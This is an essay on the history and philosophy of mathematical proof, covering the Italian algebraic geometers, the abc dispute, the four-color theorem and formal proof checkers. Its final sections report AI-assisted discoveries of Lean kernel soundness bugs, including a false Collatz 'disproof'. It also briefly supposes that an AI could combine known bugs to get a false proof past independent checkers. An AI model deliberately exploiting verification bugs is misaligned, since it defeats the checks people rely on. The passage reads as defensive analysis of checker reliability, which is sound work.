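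Grothendieck used the same expressions in the 1960s to define what Enriques had only imagined. In his theory, functions on an infinitely close point of first order have the form a + bt, where t² = 0 but t is not zero. Enriques had named his infinitely close curves, but according to Mumford he never asked what a function on one would be.

Most of the Italians' central results survived. Kunihiko Kodaira and the group around Igor Shafarevich reproved the classification of surfaces in the 1960s. Castelnuovo had looked for an algebraic proof of facts closely related to the Fundamental Theorem, and Ciliberto and Fontanari (2022) report in *Two letters by Guido Castelnuovo* that Pierre Deligne and Luc Illusie found one only in the 1980s. Oddly, their proof passes to number systems of the kind in which the Fundamental Theorem can fail. Mazur's letter lists one of Zariski's theorems about plane curves,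 which relied on Severi, among the true results whose proofs had gaps that later mathematicians filled.

The change was contentious. At the 1954 international congress in Amsterdam, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk. But mathematicians could count the nodes on Barth's surface without taking sides in that quarrel.

### Labels or understanding

The Italian school became a cautionary tale in an argument about whether mathematicians should publish speculation. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work as incomplete, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and that a large share of the credit go to whoever supplied the proof. Jaffe and Quinn thought speculation was valuable but worried that, if unlabeled, it would leave later researchers unsure what they could build on.

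Castelnuovo had followed this policy a century earlier. In 1889 he assumed an unproved principle about curves to solve a difficult problem, and said such attempts were useful if the author declared what he had assumed and what he had proved. *Guido Castelnuovo and his heritage* identifies the assumption as the Brill–Noether theorem, which mathematicians proved around 1980. Severi is the best argument for requiring such labels, but they might not be enough, since Enriques sincerely labeled an incomplete proof as fully rigorous.

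William Thurston, whose work on three-dimensional spaces Jaffe and Quinn had criticized, replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. Early in his career he had proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that others left the field. He later spent more time teaching people his way of thinking, even when this delayed complete written proofs. His approach worked well, in that others learned his methods and eventually wrote out the missing proofs. (De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" now that AI can answer questions at its frontier.)

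The Italian geometers are a difficult case for Thurston. They had a rich shared understanding and passed it on to their students, but it did not keep out Severi's errors. Thurston's view fits the record better if the people who understand a proof must include some who did not learn the subject from the proof's author.

### Voevodsky's two errors

Outside readers can still miss a mistake for years. Vladimir Voevodsky described one of his own in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem that used an algebraic structure to describe shapes up to continuous deformation. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so readers could not tell whether the theorem or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky remained sure he was right until 2013. Other mathematicians avoided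 using the theorem, but none challenged him, which he attributed partly to his and Kapranov's strong reputations.

Mathematicians normally expect a counterexample to lead them to the faulty step, as Abel's series eventually did for Cauchy's theorem. De Toffoli and Fontanari think this is why most disputes about proofs end quickly, and they mention Voevodsky as an exception.

The second error was a false lemma in a paper from the early 1990s that several groups had studied in seminars and used in their own work. Voevodsky found it only when he lectured on the material around 2000. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, but the experience frightened him and helped persuade him to turn to proof assistants.

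### The abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which connects addition with prime factors. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than d, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*).

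Mochizuki's proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on a theory he had developed largely alone. O'Neil argued that a claimant has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to decipher the proof. A small group, mostly in Japan, accepted Mochizuki's proof. In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss it, then published an objection to one step, Corollary 3.12. The proof compares measurements made in separate copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that the copies can safely be treated as identical, and that the measurements then leave so much slack that the inequality in the corollary is vacuous. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory and lacked the background to understand it.

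Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021 in the journal of his own institute in Kyoto. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. Scholze wrote in a review, quoted in a Physics Forums thread on the dispute, that the argument for the corollary is not a proof. The corollary has therefore been published as a theorem, but nLab still treats it as a conjecture. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) disagrees with both sides. It argues that Mochizuki never properly showed that the different copies exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't.

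In April 2026 Mochizuki reported early progress on writing the theory in Lean (*On the Formalization of IUT*), including an outline in code of the disputed step. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein, whose *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* takes the dispute as its main example, has pointed out that formalization may not help while the two sides disagree about what the proof says. This is true of a failed attempt, which Mochizuki could blame on a misreading. But a complete Lean proof of the conjecture, unlike an outline, would force his critics to accept the result, whatever they thought of the original papers. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes the dispute as entrenched, and neither side is known to have conceded by late 2026.

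### Warning signs

In at least one of these cases, and probably two, mathematicians avoided a doubtful result without publicly disputing it. They stopped using Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem, and Fano may have done the same with Morin's. A literature search would not reveal this, because the published record looks the same whether a theorem is doubtful or merely unpopular.

A second sign is that outsiders can't get a usable definition of the central idea. Enriques could not supply one for infinitely close curves, and Joshi makes a similar complaint about Mochizuki's copies. Reputation or position also protected the author in all three cases. Severi ran an institute, Voevodsky was famous, and Mochizuki's own institute published his proof.

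None of these signs proves that a theorem is false, and Enriques's theorem was true. Some mathematicians also complained of gaps when Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. But within a few years several independent groups had written out the details, which no comparable group has done for Mochizuki's argument.

The work of Zariski and Weil counts as a revision by the four working tests. The main Italian theorems survived it, and Barth's surface justifies one loss in a way that even Severi's followers could check. The habits they replaced do much worse on the tests. Severi's 1905 proof was only weak evidence for Enriques's, because both made the same assumption. Poincaré's proof was an independent check of the theorem, but not of the Italians' arguments for it. In the abc dispute, most of the support for Mochizuki's proof comes from people close to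 him, and his critics have not persuaded him that it contains an error.

The Italians also kept poor records of which results depended on which. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018) note in *Francesco Severi* that Castelnuovo and Severi each used Enriques's completeness theorem, whose proof had a gap, in 1905 to prove that several definitions of irregularity agree. Their results relied on that proof for five years, and survived because Poincaré, using a different method, happened to prove what the results required.

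## Proofs too long to check by hand: the four-color theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-color theorem. The Italian geometers had accepted weak proofs without noticing, but everyone could see that this proof was different, because a computer had done a large part of the work and no person could repeat it by hand.

The theorem is that any map of connected countries can be colored with at most four colors so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colors. Countries that meet only at a point may have the same color. In 1852, Francis Guthrie asked whether this was true after coloring the counties of England.

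### Kempe's argument

Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colors are then enough for every map with fewer countries. The aim is to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

Arthur Cayley showed that it is enough to consider maps where exactly three countries meet at every corner. Let such a map have F countries (counting the region outside), V corners and E borders. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula for polyhedra also holds for maps, so F + V = E + 2. Combining the two equations gives 6F − 2E = 12. If we score each country 6 − k, where k is its number of neighbors, the scores add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12. On a cube, for example, each of the six faces has four neighbors and scores 2, for a total of 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country has five neighbors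 or fewer.

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied with Cayley, tried in 1879 to show that the smallest counterexample has no such country. If a country has at most three neighbors, we can shrink it to a point, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back in a color that none of its neighbors has.

Now suppose it has four neighbors, A, B, C and D, in that order around it. If they use only three colors, the fourth is free. Otherwise, say A is red, B blue, C green and D yellow. Kempe considered the group of red and green countries reachable from A without entering a country of another color.

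- If C is not in the group, we can swap red and green throughout it. This causes no clash, because every country that borders the group is blue or yellow. A is now green, C is still green, and red is free.
- If C is in the group, a chain of red and green countries joins A to C. With the uncolored country it forms a closed loop that has B on one side and D on the other, so no chain of blue and yellow countries can join B to D. We can therefore swap blue and yellow in the group around B. B turns yellow, D stays yellow, and blue is free.

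With five neighbors, the hard case is when they use all four colors. Say the neighbors, in order, are A (red), B (blue), C (green), D (yellow) and E (blue). We can free red by a swap at A unless a red-green chain joins A to C and a red-yellow chain joins A to D. If both chains exist, the red-green chain separates B from D, so we can turn B yellow by swapping blue and yellow around B. The red-yellow chain separates E from C, so we can turn E green by swapping blue and green around E. Kempe made both swaps and concluded that blue was free.

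Either swap is safe alone, but doing both can give neighboring countries the same color. The two chains may cross at a red country, and then a yellow country in the group around B can border a green country in the group around E. The swaps turn both of them blue. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, after mathematicians had accepted the proof for 11 years. He saved enough of the argument to prove that five colors always suffice.

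### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's plan remained usable despite his mistake. A configuration is a country or a cluster of neighboring countries. It is reducible if it cannot appear in a smallest counterexample, and a set of configurations is unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set containing only reducible configurations would prove the theorem. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but he had not shown that a country with five neighbors, or pentagon, is reducible. Later mathematicians looked for larger configurations to replace the pentagon.

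Paul Wernicke found a replacement in 1904. He showed that if every country has at least five neighbors, then somewhere a pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, proves this by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch invented later:

1. Suppose that no pentagon borders a pentagon or a hexagon. Treat the score 6 − k as an electric charge. Pentagons have charge 1, hexagons 0, and larger countries a negative charge. The total is 12.
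2. Let each pentagon give one-fifth of a unit to each of its neighbors. The total is still 12, and the pentagons now have no charge.
3. A country with k ≥ 7 neighbors borders at most k/2 pentagons, since no two pentagons are next to each other. Its charge is now at most 6 − k + k/10, which is negative.
4. No country has a positive charge, so the total cannot be 12. The supposition is false.

To show that a configuration is reducible, mathematicians usually remove it, color the rest of the map, and try to put it back. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four pentagons. The ring of six countries around the diamond can be colored in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these leave suitable colors for the pentagons, and Kempe's swaps can turn each of the other 15 into one that does. So the diamond cannot appear in a smallest counterexample.

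Anyone can check 31 cases, but the number grows quickly with the size of the ring.

| Countries in the ring | Colorings to check |
|---|---|
| 6 | 31 |
| 8 | 274 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 14 | 199,291 |

Edward Moore constructed a map with no reducible configuration whose ring has 11 or fewer countries, so any proof that relies on reducible configurations must include at least one with a ring of 12 or more.

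### The proof of 1976

Heesch thought that a suitable unavoidable set existed and might have about ten thousand members. In the 1960s he and Karl Dürre began testing configurations by computer. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible by Birkhoff's method. Heesch recognized it from his list of reducible configurations. Shimamoto still asked for a fresh check, and a 26-hour computer run showed that the configuration was not reducible.

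Appel and Haken planned their proof so that it would not depend heavily on any single configuration. They first built the unavoidable set from configurations that looked likely to be reducible, and left most of the testing until later. If the computer could not show that a configuration was reducible within a time limit (90 minutes on one of their machines), they changed the discharging rules and replaced it with other configurations.

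The final version had 487 discharging rules. Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea worked through about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged countries by hand, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need five years of full-time work to check the output for one of the harder configurations. When they published the proof in December 1977, they added 450 pages of diagrams and explanations on microfiche.

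Sources disagree about the number of configurations partly because the set kept shrinking. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. The published version had 1,482, because Appel and Haken had removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one on the list. They later reduced the number to 1,405. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) gives 1,834, which may come from an intermediate count.

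### Errors and repairs

Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the working before the announcement and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and correcting the rest took five days. Haken was impressed by how easily mistakes in the proof could be fixed. The computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Haken treated the proof almost as an engineering project. Haken said that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it.

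The journal sent the proof to well-qualified referees. Frank Allaire, who checked the reducibility part, had nearly finished his own proof and had better methods for that part than Appel and Haken did. Jean Mayer went through the discharging argument with Appel step by step.

In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, checked about 40 percent of the discharging argument for his master's thesis and found a mistake, which Haken took two weeks to correct. Rumors spread that the whole proof had failed. Appel and Haken responded by explaining the error in a cheerful 1986 article. In 1989 they published a book that corrected every known error and printed the microfiche pages. Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error since.

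Haken's point about repairs is a good reason to expect the theorem to be true. The Italian geometers could have made a similar point, since later mathematicians repaired most of their proofs, but Enriques's repairs relied on his intuition, whereas a replacement configuration has to pass the same mechanical test as the original. The discharging argument is more vulnerable, because if Appel and Haken had overlooked a case there, some maps might contain none of their configurations, and nobody would know which configuration to add.

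### A cool reception

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in the summer of 1976, the audience applauded politely. Many of the mathematicians there were uneasy about the computer and suspected that the printouts hid an error. The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now that the problem had been solved by means he considered improper.

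According to Celebratio Mathematica, some critics asked how "the computer says so" differed from "von Neumann says so". Von Neumann's faulty proof about hidden variables shows why the question is serious. One difference is that other people can rerun a program or write their own, and a program has no reputation to discourage them from trying.

Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained instead that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. He said the existence of an unavoidable set of reducible configurations looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, defends the proof, arguing that people devised and understood the strategy and left only tedious work to the machine. Both are partly right. Anyone can understand why a suitable unavoidable set would prove the theorem, but nobody can say why such a set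 should exist, except by exhibiting one. Mathematicians had long accepted many proofs that don't explain their results, so Stewart's complaint is more a reason to want a better proof than to reject this one.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof posed a dilemma. His argument uses the idea of a surveyable proof, meaning one that a single person can read and check from beginning to end.

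1. On the traditional conception, a proof must be surveyable.
2. The argument for the four-color theorem is not surveyable, because nobody can check the computer's part by hand.
3. So either mathematicians have not proved the theorem, or their concept of proof has changed.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem to be true, and concluded that the concept of proof had changed. As Duede and Davey present his argument, this knowledge depends on the further premise that carefully written programs give reliable results. Only experience can support that premise, as with the reliability of laboratory equipment. Tymoczko inferred that mathematicians had begun to establish theorems partly by experiment.

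It is hard to deny that the proof is unsurveyable. Haken told the international congress in Helsinki in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" The philosophers who answered Tymoczko mostly questioned whether proofs must be surveyable, or what he inferred from that requirement.

Paul Teller argued in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. A valid derivation remains valid even if it is too long for anyone to read. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new way of checking without changing the concept of proof. Teller's distinction is sound, but in practice a community uses its checks to decide what to accept, so a new kind of check changes its standard of correctness even if everyone still agrees about what a proof is.

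In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical but denied that this was new. Someone who adds a long column of figures on paper relies on having copied them correctly, which is also an empirical matter. They were right that mathematicians had always taken this kind of risk, but that doesn't make all such risks equally acceptable. The people who objected in Toronto could reasonably ask for more evidence about a new method than about an old one.

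Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that mathematicians can know the theorem by reason alone, even with the computer's help. He compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning is entitled to use it in a proof unless she has a reason to doubt her memory. She does not have to test her memory first and add its reliability to the premises. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out steps they understood and could in principle have taken themselves. They tested it only to make sure that it was carrying out their reasoning.

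Duede and Davey defend Burge's view and point out its limits. If a neural network with an excellent record classified all the configurations as reducible, nobody would know what reasoning, if any, had led to that result, and Burge's argument would not apply. (They describe the original program as checking that four colors are enough for each configuration, but it had the harder task of showing that the colorings of the surrounding ring cause no trouble.) The argument also works better for Appel and Haken than for most other mathematicians, who had never studied the program and relied on what its authors told them about it.

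### How far does the new standard go?

Jackson (2018), in *What is a Theorem?*, argues that if mathematicians accept a computer's output as evidence that a proof exists, they should also accept weaker kinds of evidence. The Miller–Rabin test for whether a number n is prime picks a random number and uses it to look for evidence that n is not prime. The test never finds such evidence if n is prime, but if n is not prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers it could pick would reveal this. The chance that a number that isn't prime passes 50 independent picks is less than one in 10³⁰, which may well be smaller than the chance of a computer malfunction. Jackson thinks mathematicians are inconsistent when they refuse to call "n is prime" a theorem on this evidence.

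If Appel and Haken's computer worked correctly, it went through every case and its steps are part of a proof, whereas a computer that runs the Miller–Rabin test perfectly still leaves most cases unexamined. Someone who shares Teller's view can accept a new way of checking proofs and still insist that there be a proof to check. Jackson could answer that what matters is how confident people are entitled to be. But mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem did not thereby accept high probability as a substitute for proof.

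### The doubt about the hand-checked part

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to find out for their own peace of mind whether the theorem was true. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, revised 1997), they give two reasons why doubts had persisted. Nobody could verify the computer's part of the proof by hand, which they thought might be a necessary evil. They were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant to be checked by hand.

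In 1976, most philosophers and mathematicians had worried instead about the computer, although its task was well defined and other groups had also programmed it. Aberdein, in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, treats reducibility as data from the computer and the unavoidability of the set as a matter for conventional mathematics. The error Schmidt found was in the conventional part, and he had checked less than half of that part.

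Robertson and his colleagues tried to read the 1976 proof and soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant entering about 1,400 configurations into a computer by hand. They instead spent a year producing their own proof by the same general method. It has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They multiplied the charges by ten, so a country with k neighbors starts with 10(6 − k) and the charges total 120.

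Robertson and colleagues show by hand that if none of the 633 configurations is present, a country can receive at most 5 units from each neighbor. A country with k neighbors starts with 10(6 − k) units, so it ends up with at most 10(6 − k) + 5k = 60 − 5k, which is zero or less if k is 12 or more. Countries with five or six neighbors can also be handled by hand. The cases from 7 to 11 neighbors take about 13,000 lines, written in a formal language so that a person could check any one of them and a computer could check them all in minutes.

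Robertson and colleagues could have shortened their list to 609 configurations by making full use of a stronger method that Heesch had used. It replaces a configuration with something smaller instead of just removing it, which leaves fewer colorings to check. But the replacement can make a country border itself, and then no coloring is possible. The team considered the necessary safety checks too complicated and dangerous, so they allowed only simple replacements and accepted 24 more configurations.

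### Published programs and independent checks

Robertson and his colleagues put their programs and data online. Checking reducibility took about three hours on a workstation of the time, and checking the long cases of the discharging argument took about 20 minutes. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote his own programs for both parts in a different language, ran them on two kinds of processor, and found no discrepancies. Two of Thomas's students, Tom Fowler and Christopher Carl Heckman, each checked one part.

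In *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas admits that nobody had proved that the compilers (which translate programs into machine instructions) or the hardware were free of faults. But he thinks a person checking so many cases is far more likely to slip than the machines are to all make the same mistake. He also concedes that a program is much harder to check than a mathematical proof of the same length.

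These reruns are good evidence about the computation, but they all tested the same two claims. If the paper's theoretical part had been wrong, every program could have given the same result and the theorem would still have been unproved. But that part is ordinary mathematics, which a graph theorist can read. Robertson and colleagues also worried that the configurations drawn in their paper might not match those in the computer file. They suggested treating the file as the official list, and had the program confirm the one property that readers were supposed to check from the drawings.

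Later proofs have also relied on computers. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, uses only Birkhoff's original kind of reducibility but needs 2,822 configurations. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) uses a computer to work out how its discharging rules can combine. It also gives a way to color a map in time almost proportional to its size. The 1976 proof's method took time proportional to the fourth power of the number of countries, and Wilson estimated that it would need more than 11 days for a map of 1,000 countries.

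Under the definition used here, the acceptance of computer-assisted proof was a revision, at least by the late 1990s. Someone who insisted on the old standard could read the theory, write a program for the rest, and compare results. They also had a reason to doubt that a proof was reliable just because people could check it by hand. Kempe's proof and a different one that Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880 were both short and readable, but each stood for 11 years before someone found the mistake. The case for calling the change a revision is weaker for the years just after 1977, when mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on the authors and two referees for a hand-checked argument that few others had read in any detail.

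A few people thought the remedy was to use computers more. A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, proposed replacing the proof with a single run of a program. Someone would first prove that if the program output "yes", the theorem was true, and a proof checker would verify that proof. In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, including the computation and the mathematics around it.

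## Formal verification and checking the checker

Georges Gonthier wrote out the entire proof of the four-color theorem in Coq, so anyone who doubts the theorem no longer has to rely on Appel and Haken's diagrams or the later reruns of their method. They mainly have to trust the formal statement of the theorem and Coq's kernel, the small part of the program that checked every step. Mathematicians came to respect formal proofs largely because such proofs concentrate trust in this way. But a mistake in a kernel can make it accept a false proof of any statement, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several mistakes in the kernel of Lean, another proof assistant.

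### Where the trust goes

Most of a proof assistant consists of libraries, editing tools and tactics, which are programs that look for proofs. These parts are large and contain bugs. In Lean, every tactic has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel has only the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but as Lean's reference manual points out, it doesn't threaten the system's soundness.

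The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, an early proof-checking system, in 1967. He thought a system should not only have a small kernel but also store each proof in full, in a language so simple that a skeptic could write a separate program to recheck it. Logicians now call this second requirement de Bruijn's criterion.

Robin Milner's system LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), unlike de Bruijn's, did not need to store proofs. At Stanford in the early 1970s, Milner had found that stored proofs filled up the computer's memory. He then moved to Edinburgh and designed a programming language, ML, in which he could define a protected data type called "theorem". Only a short list of functions could create theorems, and each function carried out one rule of inference. The rest of the system could call these functions in any order but had no other way to make a theorem.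 Any theorem in the system must therefore have come from the rules, even though the steps were not stored. HOL Light and Isabelle follow Milner's design, while Lean and Coq store proofs as de Bruijn wanted.

### A small proof in a kernel

Take the statement that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the type of the expression is the statement it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement the user claimed. The proof of this statement is

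fun h => And.intro h.right h.left

which describes a function. Given any proof h of "A and B", it returns a proof of "B and A". The table shows how the kernel builds up the type, and what an LCF-style system would do at each step.

| Expression in Lean | What it proves | Step in an LCF-style system |
|---|---|---|
| h | A and B | Assume "A and B" |
| h.right | B | Take the second half |
| h.left | A | Take the first half |
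| And.intro h.right h.left | B and A | Join the two results |
| fun h => And.intro h.right h.left | If A and B, then B and A | Turn the assumption into an "if" |

If a faulty tactic had put h.left before h.right, the fourth line would prove "A and B". The final type would not match the claim, so the kernel would reject the proof.

Sometimes the kernel has to calculate before it can compare. Write S(n) for the number after n. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel can rewrite 2 + 2 as S(2 + 1), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. The proof is a single word stating that the two sides are equal by definition. A one-line proof can set off billions of such steps. Calculating in the kernel makes theorems that need heavy computation practical to check, but it also forces the kernel's developers to add shortcuts for speed,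 and each shortcut is another place where a bug can occur.

### The four-color theorem in Coq

Gonthier's proof, described in a 2005 report, relied on calculation of this kind. He took the 633 configurations from the proof by Robertson and colleagues and wrote a program in Coq's own language to test them. He then proved in Coq that any configuration for which the program returns "yes" is reducible. After that, the kernel only had to run the program. The 1986 draft letter in John McCarthy's files had proposed much the same thing.

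The harder part was the mathematics that earlier authors had explained with pictures. Gonthier split each border of a map into two halves, called darts. One rule takes each dart to the other half of its border, a second takes it to the next dart around the same corner, and a third to the next dart around the same country. Applying any one rule repeatedly eventually leads back to the starting dart, so each rule sorts the darts into cycles. For a connected map in the plane, the three rules together have two more cycles than there are darts. A cube has 12 edges and therefore 24 darts. It has 12 cycles for the edges, 8 for the corners and 6 for the faces, which makes 26. This is Euler's formula in a form a kernel can use in calculations. Gonthier finished by deriving the theorem for regions of the ordinary plane, so that it applied to real maps.

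In Gonthier's 2005 version, Coq's kernel also checked the part of the argument that earlier proofs had left to human readers. Someone who distrusted the use of a computer in 1976 would have even more computing to distrust here, but the kernel, a small program, checks nearly all of it, and Coq had long been used on unrelated problems.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced that he had proved the Kepler conjecture with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 percent of it. Appel and Haken's program used only whole numbers, but Hales's had to prove hundreds of inequalities about distances and angles, each for a range of values.

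The programs used interval arithmetic. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out zero. If we split the range at 0.5, the same reasoning puts the sum between 0.5 and 1.25 for the lower half and between 0.25 and 1.5 for the upper half. Both lower bounds are positive, so these two calculations prove the inequality for every x in the range. Hales's inequalities had up to six variables, so the computer had to split the ranges into a vast number of pieces. It also had to round every result in the safe direction.

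The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify it, because they had run out of energy to check the rest. The journal published it in 2005. The referees had given an honest estimate of their confidence, but nobody could say where in the proof an error might remain.

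Hales had already started a project, Flyspeck, to produce a formal proof, which his team finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the proof took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. Checking the inequalities in HOL Light took about 5,000 hours of processor time because the kernel had to justify every multiplication and rounding. But the kernel is only a few hundred lines long, so a programmer can read it in an afternoon.

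The work also led Hales to simplify the original argument, and in 2010 he and several colleagues published a list of errors in it. None of them invalidated the theorem. One part of the Flyspeck proof, a classification of the arrangements that might be denser than the grocer's stack, was done in Isabelle, and the team imported the result into HOL Light as an assumption. A skeptic therefore still has to trust both systems' kernels and check that the statement means the same thing in each.

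### Scholze's challenge

After Flyspeck, which began because referees had given up, the next famous case came from an author who was not satisfied with his own proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of Mochizuki's critics in the abc dispute, asked Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. It was the foundation for their new approach to a large part of analysis. Scholze said he was 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, but that this was not enough because so much would rest on it and few readers were likely to work through the details.

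By early June 2021, a team led by Johan Commelin had checked the part of the proof that worried Scholze most. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) described the result as a proof assistant's first real contribution to the leading edge of research. The team completed the whole theorem in July 2022. They found only small imprecisions in the original, and Commelin discovered that the proof did not need a deep result it had cited. Scholze said the project had taught him what made his argument work. This is some evidence against the complaint that formal proof gives certainty without understanding, though in this project people wrote the formal proof themselves.

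Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, about 26 times the length of Flyspeck. Nobody will read a proof that long from beginning to end, so trust in it depends almost entirely on whether the theorem is stated correctly and the checker is reliable.

### A false disproof

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

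On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It left no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey had written in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, Lean's statement of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have "disproved" any theorem.

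Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when a user defined a new data type by nesting it inside another type, the kernel built a simplified version of the definition and never checked the parts this version left out. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

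Bailey's nanoda did check those pieces, but it had an unrelated bug that made it skip verifying the name of a type in one kind of expression. Kumar's file had an expression of this kind in the place that Lean's kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug earlier, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the file had passed a slightly older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the design of Lean's kernel.

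Lean's June presentation (2026) recommended independent kernels because disagreement between them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This is true, but it doesn't help when both kernels accept the same bad proof. If each kernel wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, both will accept only one in a million, provided that their errors are unrelated and the bad proofs arise by accident. But someone looking for a bad proof that both kernels accept, or an AI that has read the lists of bugs for both, can deliberately combine the errors in one proof.

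Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the front end that processes such code would have rejected the faulty definition. Kumar's file used a small program to send the definition straight to the kernel, so some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura thought this was misguided, because an attacker could get around the front end in other ways, for instance by writing Lean's compiled files directly. Relying on another part of the system to filter the kernel's input would also defeat the purpose of having a kernel, which is to check proofs without having to trust the rest of the system.

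### More bugs in August

Lean's July 22 release notes (2026) describe a bug, earlier than the Collatz one, that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. Lean's August release notes (2026) mark which of these were soundness bugs and which could also get past comparator, a tool that exports a proof and rechecks it separately. Selsam then found three more ways to prove False with OpenAI's internal models, and de Moura published a second postmortem on August 24.

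The table draws on these notes and on Lean's September release notes (2026).

| Bug | Found by | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions could contain variables with no meaning | Hulin | Separate rechecking was unaffected |
| Pieces of nested definitions went unchecked | Kumar's file | An older nanoda also failed, through another bug |
| The kernel's answers depended on earlier questions | Selsam | nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that used it |
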